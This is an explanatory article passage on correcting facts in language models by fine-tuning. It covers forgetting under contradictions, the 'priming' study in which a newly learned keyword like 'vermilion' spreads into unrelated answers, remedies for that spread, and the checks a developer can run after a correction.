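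Limiting which parts of the network could change helped the model keep unrelated facts when there were few contradictions. When only the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new facts could change, the model kept 60 per cent of the unrelated facts after 10 contradictions, but only 20 per cent after 1,000. With MEMIT, a method for editing facts in a model, it kept 60 per cent after 1,000 contradictions but learned only a fifth of the new facts.

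Contradictions may be easier to spot before training. Using a model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell new, familiar and contradictory facts apart about 95 per cent of the time. Clemente and colleagues suggest that a model might then keep both versions of a fact with their context, as people do when they remember that astronomers used to call Pluto a planet. They didn't test this, but a developer could easily try it by writing "Until 2006, astronomers classed Pluto as a planet" instead of training the model only on the new classification.

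The damage may be larger or smaller in current models. The largest model in the study, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights and dates from 2021, and GPT-2 is two years older. The model had also only just learned the contradicted facts in fine-tuning, whereas a developer usually wants to correct errors from the original training. The experiment needs to be repeated on a recent model, with errors from its original training.

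### One surprising text

A model can also bring a newly learned fact into answers where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,320 short texts, which ranged from true statements to random words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, each a colour, place, job or food. They inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, usually for 20 to 40 updates in a row.

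One of the texts said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

Sun and colleagues call this *priming*. They measured it by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, across a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme:

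$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T_j)}$$

Here $w$ is the keyword and $T_j$ is a prompt such as "The color of sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" after that prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 gives the same ratio, although the model would still hardly ever write the word. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a noticeable problem, but the researchers confirmed that models wrote the keywords more often as their probabilities rose.

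The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Priming was much weaker when the prompt was on a different theme from the text, so a text about a colour mostly affected answers about colours. The pattern appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, even with 20 updates between them.

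One explanation is that a surprising text requires a bigger change to the weights, and a bigger change affects other outputs more. As this would predict, the better PaLM 2 had learned a text in the first few updates, the more priming the text caused. But Gemma and Llama didn't show this correlation, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

They found two remedies. The first is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word more gradually, for example by introducing a warm red pigment before naming vermilion. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Simple paraphrases reduced priming less.

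The other remedy is to discard the largest changes to the weights. Sun and colleagues had expected these to matter most, but when they discarded the top 8 per cent and kept the rest, the median priming score in PaLM 2 fell by 96 per cent. The model still learned the text, and its general ability to predict words didn't suffer. The method also worked in Gemma and Llama, though these were small versions, with about 2 and 7 billion weights.

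Some corrections are surprising in this way. A correction should spread very little if the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.245, as with "Canberra" in the earlier example. If that probability is only 0.0005, the developer has more reason to worry and may want to rewrite the training text. When the fact is needed in only one conversation, it may be better to put it in the prompt, where Sun and colleagues found a much weaker link between surprise and priming.

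### Checks to run after a correction

Before making a correction, a developer should record the model's answers to a broad set of questions. Afterwards, the developer should ask the question whose answer was corrected in several wordings that weren't in the training data, and in other languages if the model's users speak them. For the question about Australia, one wording could be "Where does Australia's parliament meet?"

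The unrelated questions should include some on the same theme as the correction, because priming was strongest there. A model that now gives Canberra as the capital of New Zealand has applied the correction too broadly. Other questions should be on distant subjects, since the facts that GPT-2 forgot were unrelated to the ones it was learning. It helps to compare individual answers as well as the overall score, because a model that loses 40 facts and gains 40 others will score the same as before.

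The developer should repeat all these tests after the next round of training, even if that training is harmless and on another subject. If the old error has returned, the obvious thing to try is mixing the corrected question into later training. This would be the nearest equivalent of the recall practice that Butler recommends for students, but experiments would have to show whether it protects a model's corrections as well.
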